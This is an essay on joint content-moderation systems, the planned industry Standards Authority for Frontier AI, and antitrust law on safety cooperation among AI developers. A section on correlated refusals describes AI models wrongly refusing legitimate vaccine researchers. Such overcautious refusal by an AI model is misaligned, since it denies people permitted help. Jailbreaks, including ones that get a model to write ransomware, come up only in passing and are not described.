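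Douek concludes that an unaccountable group of companies can be as bad for public debate as an unaccountable monopoly. The danger grows as joint systems spread to less clear-cut material. Platforms began with child abuse imagery and moved on to terrorism and foreign influence campaigns, and by 2020 people were proposing similar databases for deepfakes. The companies hesitated over the terrorism database in 2016, partly because one technology officer expected governments to "come knocking" once they heard of it, but announced it within months under pressure from European legislators.

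### The OnlyFans allegations

In February 2022 FanCentro, a competitor of the subscription site OnlyFans, and several adult performers made an accusation in court that closely fits Llansó's criticism. They alleged that people behind OnlyFans had bribed Meta employees to put performers who promoted rival sites on a terrorism blacklist. They said this led other platforms to suppress the performers' posts too, through GIFCT's database. Meta and OnlyFans said the claims had no merit, and GIFCT said it knew of no evidence for them.

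In November 2022 a federal judge in San Francisco refused to dismiss the performers' claims against Meta. A judge must assume at that stage that the allegations are true, so the ruling is not evidence for them. No known ruling has found that anyone paid a bribe.

Part of the story is hard to reconcile with how the database works, because a hash identifies one picture and its near copies. Blacklisting a performer would have meant adding a hash for every new photograph she posted. Something inside Meta would more easily explain a fall in traffic to whole accounts.

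But the case supports the argument about secrecy whether or not the allegations were true, because the performers had no way to check whether their pictures were in the database. A check would have been easy, since they could have hashed their photographs and GIFCT could have looked for matches without revealing anything else. A negative result wouldn't have ruled out entries that someone had since deleted, but it would have been much better evidence than a denial.

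### Do members really decide for themselves?

GIFCT's main reply to its critics is that members judge each match by their own rules, so a mistaken entry shouldn't spread. Douek doubts that this protects much in practice, because most small companies lack the time to judge each match. They can only accept the large platforms' judgement as a whole or reject it.

But small companies may do worse without the offer of a shared system. JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site run by one man in Poland, became popular with supporters of the Islamic State. He could not moderate Arabic content, and one option was to remove everything written in Arabic. Joining GIFCT let him remove the propaganda and leave the rest, so the shared system protected more speech than one company acting alone would have.

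Douek would keep joint systems but restrict and supervise them. They suit material that is illegal, fairly easy to define, and hard for small companies to detect with their own tools. If material is lawful and people disagree about it, each platform should set its own rule and defend it in public. Independent experts should be able to audit the shared decisions, and when someone wins an appeal at one platform, the shared entry should be corrected for all of them.

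Audits can also fail. The Global Network Initiative, which Google and Yahoo helped found in 2008, audited companies' respect for privacy and free expression. Its audits missed how much data the US government was collecting from several members, which Edward Snowden's leaks revealed in 2013. An appeal that corrects a mistake everywhere it was copied seems more dependable, because the person appealing has the most reason to look for the mistake.

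### When every model refuses

Suppose 1,000 vaccine researchers each ask five developers' models a legitimate question that sounds dangerous, and each developer wrongly refuses 5% of them. If the developers use identical filters, all five refuse the same 50 researchers. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse any one researcher is 0.05⁵, or about one in three million, so almost every researcher can get an answer from at least one developer.

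People who want to make a weapon also benefit from the variety. If their questions look just like the researchers', no rule about refusals can help one group without helping the other. In practice, rules can separate the two groups to some extent. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found that how often a model refuses harmless requests is almost unrelated to how often it complies with harmful ones. So developers could agree on which harmful requests to refuse and still differ in how they treat harmless ones, which would leave most of the researchers with an alternative.

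Douek's worry about secrecy applies more strongly to refusals. Someone whose post disappears at least knows that a platform removed it, but a researcher who gets a refusal can't tell whether it came from the model's training, a filter that several companies share, or a warning about her from another developer. Complaining may not help, because a developer that bought its filter may be unable to change it.

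Developers that share a filter could also share the results of appeals. A researcher would prove once who she is and what she works on, and all five companies would accept her questions. The companies would need to guard against people who steal or borrow these permissions. The process would also be slow, which would be a serious problem for a hospital's security staff during a break-in, though it would matter little for a vaccine project.

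Other parts of the argument apply less well to AI. Douek is concerned with public debate, which benefits when platforms draw different lines. A refusal to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious doesn't silence anyone's opinion. The content cartel argument is therefore strongest against common rules on politics, religion or sex, and weaker against common rules on weapons, where the remaining problem is telling researchers from attackers.

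### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He wanted to model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokers in the United States. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that most of the money would probably have to come from industry, because the body would need first-rate staff and a lot of computing power.

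FINRA is a private organisation with legal backing. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join, and it can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also published plans. According to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, all three men wanted independent outsiders to test models before release and a single body to set standards and certify compliance. They disagreed about how much power the federal government should have. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the companies were already in talks when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called publicly in September for coordination on testing and auditing.

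Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body with federal oversight, and the White House drafted an executive order. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the order stalled because it didn't win enough support within the administration. The Chinese journalist 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

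The result was the plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would have four main tasks:

- supporting tests by third parties before a model's release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how developers should carry out the promises they have already made
- certifying auditors

The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should also test models itself. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members thought it had too few resources. No one had specified what the authority could do to a company that broke its rules.

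Supporters have a reasonable case. The developers know more than anyone about how their safeguards fail, and they can pay for tests that a government institute might struggle to afford. Congress was moving slowly and the White House had told the industry to go first, so the realistic alternative in September 2026 may have been no common standard. Incident reports in one format would also be more useful than reports in three different ones.

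But copying FINRA without the SEC would leave Douek's objection unanswered. A broker that FINRA treats unfairly can appeal to the SEC, a public agency, and then to court. A small developer that failed the new authority's test might be able to appeal only to a body founded by its three largest competitors. It could sue under antitrust law, which sets some limits on how competitors write standards, but a lawsuit is slower and more expensive than an appeal.

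Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the large American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but, according to The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026), doesn't think a small group of Silicon Valley companies should be in charge. Gomez sells competing models, so he has an interest in saying this, much as the three companies have an interest in writing the standard. Bill Gates also said that self-regulation wasn't enough for AI, and he is harder to dismiss as a rival.

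According to 李, a former participant in the Frontier Model Forum's work criticised companies and policymakers for sometimes responding to fears about a risk by founding a new organisation, whether or not it solves the problem. Douek similarly argues that platforms can look responsible simply by announcing that they are working together.

### Small companies and open models

A standard can keep out competitors unintentionally. Suppose the required tests and audits cost $5 million for each new model. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion and a quarter of revenue for a start-up with sales of $20 million. The authority could avoid most of this problem by covering only models above a certain level of ability, since few small companies build those. But the authority would set that threshold, so its founders could influence which competitors had to pay.

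A standard that requires account bans or a filter on every answer makes no sense for open-weight models, which people run on their own computers. If customers came to expect certification, developers of these models could lose business even though their models had become no more dangerous. According to 李, Meta and many developers of open models probably wouldn't be part of the first round of assessments, though they could be later if their models became capable enough. That would spare them the cost at first, but others could write the standard before they joined.

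Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues that excluding people harms safety as well as competition. Researchers increasingly need a few companies' permission to access the most advanced models, and he thinks safety depends on many capable people looking for errors. This is a good argument for giving outside researchers access to models. It doesn't show that developers should publish a dangerous model's parameters, because researchers can study a model without everyone else having a copy.

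The blogger thezvi argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that a law can't deal with catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks, if an exemption lets anyone publish any model they like as long as it is open. The weakest-link argument supports the same conclusion, since a standard for closed models alone stops helping once an open model can do the same harm.

The planned authority also has a rival, the Open Secure AI Alliance. If both publish standards, a developer that found one unfair could follow the other, and outsiders could compare how well each worked. But developers might pick the less demanding one, as banks before the 2008 financial crisis could pick the credit-rating agency that rated their products highest.

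### What the White House accord added

The three companies had hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but in early December they had not yet announced that it was open. By then the White House had its own arrangement, a voluntary accord that President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a committee of each company's board to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It covers Meta and Nvidia, which the authority's founders might have struggled to bring in.

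The accord had no deadlines at first, but the companies agreed to some in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold the board committee's first meeting.

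The Standards Authority was supposed to certify auditors, but the companies have to hire theirs before it has certified anyone. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) asked in September who would choose the watchdogs. For now, the companies choose their own. The accord gives the six companies a common procedure but no common rule, because each writes its own minimum standards.

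### Rules set by law

The European Union's AI Act sets broad duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, such as assessing and reducing serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains in detail how companies can meet those duties. Independent experts wrote the code after hearing from developers, researchers and campaign groups. A company that signs it can use it to show that it is complying with the Act. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show compliance in some other way.

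The AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models* lists Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the code's signers in August 2025. Meta declined, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright.

Meta's refusal to sign the code has less effect than refusing a purely voluntary pledge would, because Meta can't opt out of the Act. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta's safety framework still became more detailed as legal deadlines approached. The code also allows the variety Douek wants to protect, since a developer with a better method than the code's can use it and defend it to the regulator.

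| | Who writes the rules? | Who has to follow them? | What happens to a company that doesn't? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | FINRA, with the SEC's approval | Firms that sell securities to the public | Fines or expulsion |
| Standards Authority, as planned | A body founded by three developers | Undecided | Undecided |
| White House accord | Each company, for itself | The six signers | Nothing specified |
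| EU code of practice | Independent experts | Signers, though the Act binds the others too | Fines under the Act |

A government can also make rules that nobody outside it can examine. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that the White House had a framework for evaluating these models but chose not to publish it. A developer whose model is held back under a secret standard is in much the same position as the performers who couldn't search GIFCT's database. Particular tests may need to stay secret, since publishing them can show attackers what to look for, but it's harder to justify hiding how dangerous a model must be before the government blocks it.

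Three bills before Congress would make more of this public. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet government safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a release, while the FRONTIER Act has no binding federal standards. Both would leave testing to independent organisations.

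Legislation is slow. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed, and open-weight models could catch up with today's closed ones in cybersecurity well before then, judging by Epoch AI's estimate of the gap. An industry body could in principle change a test within a week of someone finding a new jailbreak. It may make sense for the law to determine who must meet a standard and who hears appeals, and for a specialist body to keep the tests up to date, which is roughly how the SEC and FINRA divide the work.

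### Do companies keep joint promises?

In February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, 20 technology companies signed an accord against the deceptive use of AI in that year's elections. The signers included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and X. They made eight commitments about fake images, audio and video of candidates and about false information given to voters.

Some companies did what they had promised. OpenAI said that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of American candidates in the month before the presidential election. But OpenAI had announced in January, a month before the accord, that its image generator would decline such requests, so it would probably have refused them anyway. Meta reported that AI-generated material about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all the misinformation its fact-checkers rated. That is good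 news about the elections but weak evidence that the accord worked, since there may never have been much such material to remove.

In August 2024, X gave paying users an image generator through Grok, and they were soon posting fake pictures of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. It is debatable whether X broke its commitments under the accord, because many of the pictures were obvious jokes, which the accord didn't cover. The accord didn't appoint anyone to decide. Two of its central commitments were only to "seek" to detect deceptive material and to "seek" to deal with it appropriately, and each company reported on its own work in its own way.

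The White House accord improves on this in one respect, because its promises have dates and some are easy to check. After 31 December anyone can ask each of the six companies for the name of its auditor. But the auditors have no deadline, and their reports will go to a committee of each company's own board.

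## What antitrust law lets competitors agree on

Antitrust law applies when AI developers agree with one another to meet a standard, ban a customer or pass on a warning, whatever their motives, because they are competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that restrains trade. The Supreme Court reads the Act as forbidding only unreasonable restraints, because a literal reading would forbid almost any contract. For example, a company that promises to buy all its chips from one supplier restrains trade, since it can't then buy them from another.

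### Agreements and how courts judge them

An agreement doesn't have to be written down, and a court can infer one from emails or meetings. But companies that act alike because they watch one another haven't made an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers complained that regional telephone companies had all stayed out of one another's territory. The Supreme Court held that this wasn't enough for a lawsuit, because each company could have had its own reasons. A developer that copies a rival's published policy is therefore fairly safe, as long as neither has promised the other anything.

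Accepting an invitation to act together is riskier. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema operator sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight and asked each to impose the same restrictions on cheaper cinemas. Nobody could show that the distributors had talked to one another. The Court still found an agreement, because each distributor knew the others had received the same request, and each had little reason to comply alone. If a safety group wrote to five developers and asked each to refuse certain requests provided the others did, those that complied could face the same argument.

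Courts then apply one of two main tests. Under the per se rule, a plaintiff only has to prove that competitors made a prohibited kind of agreement, such as one to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, and the court doesn't consider their reasons. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that most cases instead fall under the rule of reason, under which courts weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

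Suppose several developers share jailbreaks with one another and a business customer sues them. Under the rule of reason, the customer first has to show that the exchange harmed competition, perhaps because the developers also learned one another's release dates and stopped rushing to release their products. The developers can respond that the exchange made their products more secure. The customer can still win by showing that the developers could have achieved the same benefit with less harm to competition, for instance by not sharing release dates.

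The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can bring antitrust cases. Private plaintiffs who win receive three times what they lost, plus their lawyers' fees. If an illegal agreement adds $2 a month to the price of a chatbot for five million subscribers, they lose $120 million in a year and can recover $360 million. They can collect the full amount from any one of the companies in the agreement, and that company has no right to make the others contribute.

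### Safety as a defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers used to forbid its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners and leave the public with dangerous buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the prediction was true. Congress had already decided that competition was good for quality and safety as well as for prices, so a defendant couldn't ask a judge to decide otherwise. The Court added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

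This is awkward for AI developers, because the best-known argument for cooperating on safety, that competition makes them cut their testing, is very close to what the engineers said. Developers would do better to argue that their agreement helps competition. For example, customers can't easily tell how well a model resists attack, so a common test would let them compare models and reward the safer ones.

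In November, a panel of antitrust experts answered questions about safety agreements for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One expert cited the engineers' case as a reason that agencies and courts arguably may not weigh safety benefits against harm to competition. The expert also worried that if safety could justify less competition, companies would soon ask judges to consider many other social goals.

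The 1978 decision left a little room for professions to set ethical rules, because the Court accepted that these can sometimes promote competition. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* suggests that a professional body for AI engineers, comparable to the American Medical Association, could forbid its members to build unsafe AI. Courts would apply the rule of reason only if the standard came from a professional body, corrected a market failure such as customers' ignorance, and did not directly affect price or output. The last condition looks hard to meet, since a rule against building certain systems is a rule about output. The paper claims only that lawyers could plausibly make the argument, not that they would win.

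Courts are more likely to allow safety standards than bans on competition, but only if the process for setting the standards is fair. *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a code for electrical wiring that many American states and cities adopted as law. The code allowed steel pipes for cables, and a maker of plastic pipes proposed allowing plastic too. The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. A jury awarded the plastic company $3.8 million in damages, which antitrust law triples.

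The steel companies had broken none of the association's rules, and they said that burning plastic was dangerous, but the Supreme Court refused to protect them from the lawsuit. It explained that courts tolerate private standards when experts judge products on their merits and the procedure prevents companies with a financial interest from biasing the result. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could face a similar problem. If developers of closed models voted to require account bans, which developers of open-weight models can't carry out, they would look rather like the steel companies, even if the rule made sense.

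### Two cases about clean cars

Carmakers have twice faced antitrust cases over cooperation that was supposed to reduce pollution. The first arose from a joint research programme on exhaust fumes, which the American carmakers set up in the 1950s in response to smog in Los Angeles. They agreed to share any resulting patents royalty-free. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had used the programme to make sure none of them got ahead of the others.

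According to the government, the companies agreed to fit new devices only on a common date. They allegedly delayed one that captured fumes from the engine's crankcase, and in 1964 they agreed to tell California that they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. California then approved four devices made by outside companies, so the law would require exhaust controls on 1966 cars. The carmakers soon found that they could meet the earlier date with their own equipment.

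The case ended in a settlement in October 1969, without a trial, a fine or any admission of guilt. The companies promised not to agree with each other to hold back pollution controls, and not to exchange confidential information about them. They also had to give anyone who asked a free license to the patents they had shared.

Sharing patents could work as obstruction because it removed much of the reward for inventing something first. Each carmaker also had reason to hope that nobody would invent a working device, since few buyers would pay extra for cleaner exhaust and regulators could require the device of every company once one had shown that it worked. AI developers are in a similar position with safeguards that annoy customers. If one developer proves that it can stop nearly all attacks at low cost, its rivals will find it harder to claim that this can't be done.

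The second case concerned diesel cars in Europe. These cars can reduce nitrogen oxide emissions by injecting a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust, and the more they inject, the cleaner the exhaust. From 2009 to 2014, engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met regularly to discuss the technology. They agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should go between refills, and told each other how much AdBlue their cars would use on average.

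The European Commission decided in July 2021 that Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler had formed a cartel, even though they had not fixed any prices. Each had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, and their agreement assured each that the others wouldn't compete by doing so. The fines totaled €875 million, about €502 million for Volkswagen and €373 million for BMW. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission had never before punished a cartel purely for limiting technical development, and it reduced the fines by a fifth for that reason.

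The Commission also told the companies which parts of their cooperation were acceptable: agreeing on a standard nozzle for filling the tank, discussing the quality of the fluid, and jointly developing a software platform for controlling the dose. AI developers that agree on a format for reporting jailbreaks are doing something like standardising the nozzle. If they agreed not to block more attacks than the law requires, they would be doing what the carmakers did with the tanks.

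Neither case makes a common minimum illegal. The carmakers got into trouble for limiting how far or how soon any of them would exceed the minimum. AI developers who set a common minimum should therefore state openly that anyone may exceed it, and their staff shouldn't use meetings to reassure one another that nobody plans to.

### American protections for cooperation

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange a "cyber threat indicator" or a defensive measure for cybersecurity purposes. An indicator can be a method of defeating a security control, so the exemption plausibly covers a jailbreak that gets a model to write ransomware. It probably doesn't cover one that produces advice on nerve agents, because that endangers people rather than computer systems.

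Under the exemption, breaking a consumer product's terms of service doesn't by itself make someone a cybersecurity threat, though that is often all a developer can prove about a suspicious customer. The Act also expressly does not permit boycotts or exchanges of customer lists, prices or plans for future competition. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the Act already covers relevant research shared between AI developers, but would prefer Congress to say so.

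The Act was set to expire after ten years, at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports two lapses, the first during the government shutdown of autumn 2025. In early December 2026, the Act was in force under a temporary measure that ran only until December 11 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026).

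Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections to 2035. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that they hope to attach the extension to the annual defence bill. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, won't accept a long renewal without a provision on speech.

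Sharing warnings wouldn't become illegal if the Act lapsed again. In a joint statement in 2014, before the Act existed, the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law shouldn't block legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. They reasoned that such information is usually technical and seldom reveals prices or business plans, and they said they would judge the sharing under the rule of reason. A company that relied on the statement would have a good defence but no exemption, so it might have to pay lawyers to argue its case in court.

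The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research. Courts automatically apply the rule of reason to companies that carry out a joint venture by contract. If the companies notify the government within 90 days, a plaintiff who wins can recover only the actual loss. In the chatbot example, that would reduce the award from $360 million to $120 million. Felstead thinks the Act probably covers developers that jointly design attacks to test their models, or that exchange technical benchmarks. The Act excludes agreements that restrict marketing or distribution, and exchanges of price or sales information that the research doesn't need.

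Since 2004 this Act has also covered bodies that write technical standards, if their procedures are open and balanced and include a right of appeal. This protection doesn't extend to the companies that take part in those bodies. If the Standards Authority for Frontier AI qualified, a small developer that it treated unfairly could recover only actual losses from the authority, but could still seek triple damages from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

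Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, as Singh recommended for Project Glasswing. In a 2000 letter, the department told an electricity research institute that it did not intend to challenge a plan for energy companies to share information about cyber threats. Such a letter covers only the department's current intentions and doesn't bind private plaintiffs, who bring most American antitrust cases.

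### The missing guidelines

From 2000 to 2024, companies could also consult the agencies' *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*. The guidelines explained how officials would analyse a joint project and defined "safety zones" for collaborations they would normally not challenge. One zone covered collaborations with a combined market share of 20% or less. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could compete with it. The largest AI developers would often have been outside both zones because there are so few of them, but they could still have followed the guidelines' reasoning.

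The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying the guidelines no longer reflected the law. American Action Forum's *AI Algorithmic Pricing and Information Exchanges* reports that the agencies offered no replacement and advised businesses to "review the relevant statutes and caselaw". Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the FTC and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

In February 2026 the two agencies opened a joint inquiry into what new guidelines should contain. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them for guidance on AI safety and security. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University made an economic case for joint AI research before products reach the market. It argued that a company does too little basic research alone because it can't capture all the benefits of its discoveries. Few companies also have all the chips,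 data and skills a project needs. This argument is stronger for research on safeguards than for most research, since much of the benefit goes to people who aren't customers.

The agencies were still working on the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In November, most of the Chamber's experts rejected a special exemption for AI, and several wanted guidance or quick business review letters instead. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought Congress would write an incoherent exemption, but wasn't confident today's agencies would do much better.

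Some senators want an antitrust exemption, at least for sharing information. Adam Schiff and Jim Banks drafted the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which concerns how antitrust law applies to sharing information about the risks of frontier models. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense bill earlier in the year.

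An earlier draft by the Law Reform Institute, which Felstead supports, shows how such a law could work. It would exempt any exchange of information or assistance meant to prevent, investigate or reduce a frontier model risk. Unlike the 2015 Act, it would clearly cover a warning about nerve agents. It would protect companies from damages, but the Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a court to stop conduct that harmed competition.

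### European competition law

American developers with customers in Europe must also follow European law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union serves much the same purpose as Section 1. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, note that fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover and that private claims can be even larger. They cite a British claim against Mastercard for £14 billion on behalf of 46 million consumers. That case later settled for £200 million, so the amounts plaintiffs claim are a poor guide to what companies pay.

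Article 101(1) prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that have the object or effect of restricting competition. A concerted practice is looser than an agreement. In 2009 the EU's highest court held that a single meeting could be enough to establish one, in a case about Dutch mobile phone operators that had discussed cutting what they paid dealers. If staff from several AI developers met to discuss a jailbreak and one of them mentioned next month's prices, the others could be liable for listening unless they objected.

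Article 101(3) then allows an otherwise forbidden agreement if it meets four conditions:

- it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress
- consumers get a fair share of the benefit
- it restricts competition no more than necessary
- it leaves substantial competition in place

In principle this applies to any agreement, including one that an American court would condemn per se, but an agreement whose purpose is to restrict competition rarely meets the conditions in practice.

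European courts have sometimes been more willing than American ones to consider public goals other than competition. In 2002 the EU's highest court let the Dutch bar forbid lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants, because the rule protected lawyers' independence. An American court might well have asked only whether the rule helped competition. But in rulings on football and skating in December 2023, the EU court said that this reasoning doesn't apply to agreements whose object is to restrict competition.

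The European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023, are much more detailed than any current US guidance. A technical standard normally raises no problem if the process of writing it is open to anyone and transparent, nobody has to follow it, and everyone can use it on fair terms. A separate regulation exempts joint research by competitors whose combined market share is no more than 25%.

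The guidelines also have a chapter on sustainability agreements, which lets companies set common standards on matters such as pollution or animal welfare if certain conditions hold. One condition is that each company remains free to do better than the standard, which the diesel carmakers had in effect promised not to do. The chapter doesn't mention AI misuse, but its list of goals is open-ended, and the same conditions would suit a common minimum for safeguards.

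### Five agreements in order of risk

No American court seems to have ruled on a safety agreement between AI developers, so any ranking has to rely on older cases from other industries.

| Agreement | Likely American test | Legal risk | What would increase it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing attack signals | Exempt, or rule of reason | Low | Including prices, release dates or customer lists |
| Joint testing | Rule of reason | Low for released models | Revealing unreleased products |
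| Common minimum | Rule of reason | Moderate | Shutting out rivals, or promising not to exceed it |
| Agreed customer bans | Either test | High | Banning competitors or lawful users |
| Agreed refusals | Often the per se rule | Highest | Refusing requests that are legal and that customers value |

*Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925) is a close precedent for sharing signals about dishonest customers. In the early 1920s, American builders could reserve cement for a particular job at a fixed price. Some reserved the full amount from several manufacturers and took all of it if the price rose. The manufacturers compared records to find these builders, and also exchanged lists of customers who hadn't paid. The Supreme Court allowed this because the manufacturers were protecting themselves from fraud and each still decided for itself whom to supply. A scammer who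 opens accounts with five chatbots is much like those builders, so developers may have a defence even where the 2015 Act doesn't apply.

Joint testing carries almost as little antitrust risk if the models are already on sale, since any rival could buy access. Testing an unreleased model is riskier because the tester learns what its competitor will soon sell, and perhaps when. A developer can reduce this risk by having an outside evaluator run the tests and report only the safety results.

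A common minimum is harder to judge because it affects what companies sell. The law is fairly lenient if an open process produces the minimum and companies can ignore it at their own commercial risk. The legal risk grows if companies enforce it together. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a gas association refused its seal of approval to a new burner, and gas companies then refused to supply gas to anyone who used it. The Supreme Court let the burner's maker sue without showing wider harm to the public. AI developers might face a similar claim if they certified models and then agreed with cloud companies not to host uncertified ones.

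Encouragement from the White House wouldn't protect AI developers from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up the price of petrol argued that federal officials knew of the scheme and approved. The Court said officials can't give immunity unless Congress has provided for it. Companies are safe when they do what a law requires, as Felstead notes, and they may also jointly ask for such a law.

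Agreeing on bans is risky for competitors because courts have long been hostile to joint refusals to deal. In the 1930s, a guild of American dress designers refused to supply shops that also sold cheap copies of their designs. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal, and would have been even if copying had been against the law. AI developers can probably share evidence that rivals are copying their models through distillation, but an agreement to cut off every suspected copier would closely resemble the guild's boycott.

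In 1985 the Court softened this rule, limiting automatic condemnation mainly to boycotts by companies that have market power or control something competitors need. The leading developers may well have both. The simplest protection is for each company to decide for itself how to respond to a warning. The child-safety programme Lantern already requires this, which protects participating companies from antitrust claims and keeps innocent users from being banned by mistake.

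Agreed refusals come last because *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* is probably right that courts usually treat a joint refusal to produce something as illegal per se. How much this matters depends on the request. If all developers agree not to generate child abuse images, they restrict no lawful trade, and it is hard to imagine who could successfully sue. An agreement among them not to write exploits, however, would take away a service that professional security testers legitimately buy.

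Developers could argue that courts know too little about AI to condemn such an agreement without a full hearing. Felstead notes that the Supreme Court has sometimes declined to apply the per se rule to arrangements judges had little experience with. But an agreement that avoids the per se rule must still pass the rule of reason, and the engineers' case would make it difficult to count public safety in its favour. Agreements to slow development or hold back a model face the same difficulty on a larger scale.

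### Does fear of the law prevent cooperation?

Felstead argues that fear of a long and embarrassing case deters companies even from lawful cooperation, although agencies with limited staff would probably have better things to investigate. Hua and Belfield believe that careful design can solve most legal problems in Europe, but that legal uncertainty could still discourage companies from cooperating.

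A company could easily be more cautious than is good for the public. Suppose sharing warnings is worth $1 million a year to a developer and $50 million to everyone else, and the developer's lawyers see a 1% chance of a lawsuit costing $200 million. The expected legal cost is $2 million, which is more than the developer would gain, so it keeps quiet even though the public would gain far more than $2 million.

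There is little evidence that fear of antitrust law discourages AI developers from collaborating on safety. Felstead's main example is the 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. He suggests that they may have limited it to released models for fear of regulators, but they could equally have wanted to keep their unreleased products secret, regardless of antitrust law. The International Center for Law & Economics told the agencies that the harm lies in collaborations that never occur, but its AI example is the same exercise, taken from Felstead's article. Anthropic has at least said publicly that clearer law would help determine whether and how developers can work together on standards.

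Other facts suggest that the law isn't much of an obstacle to the safer kinds of cooperation. Six companies signed the Frontier Model Forum's agreement on sharing information in March 2025, only three months after the agencies withdrew their guidelines. Platforms have shared signals about terrorism and child abuse for years. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

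Some sceptics also doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". In September, Ferguson said in a personal capacity that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, quotes him as saying that the regulations would protect the leading companies from challengers. His remarks concerned a request to coordinate a slower pace of development, and someone could share his suspicion and still support a narrow law on warnings.

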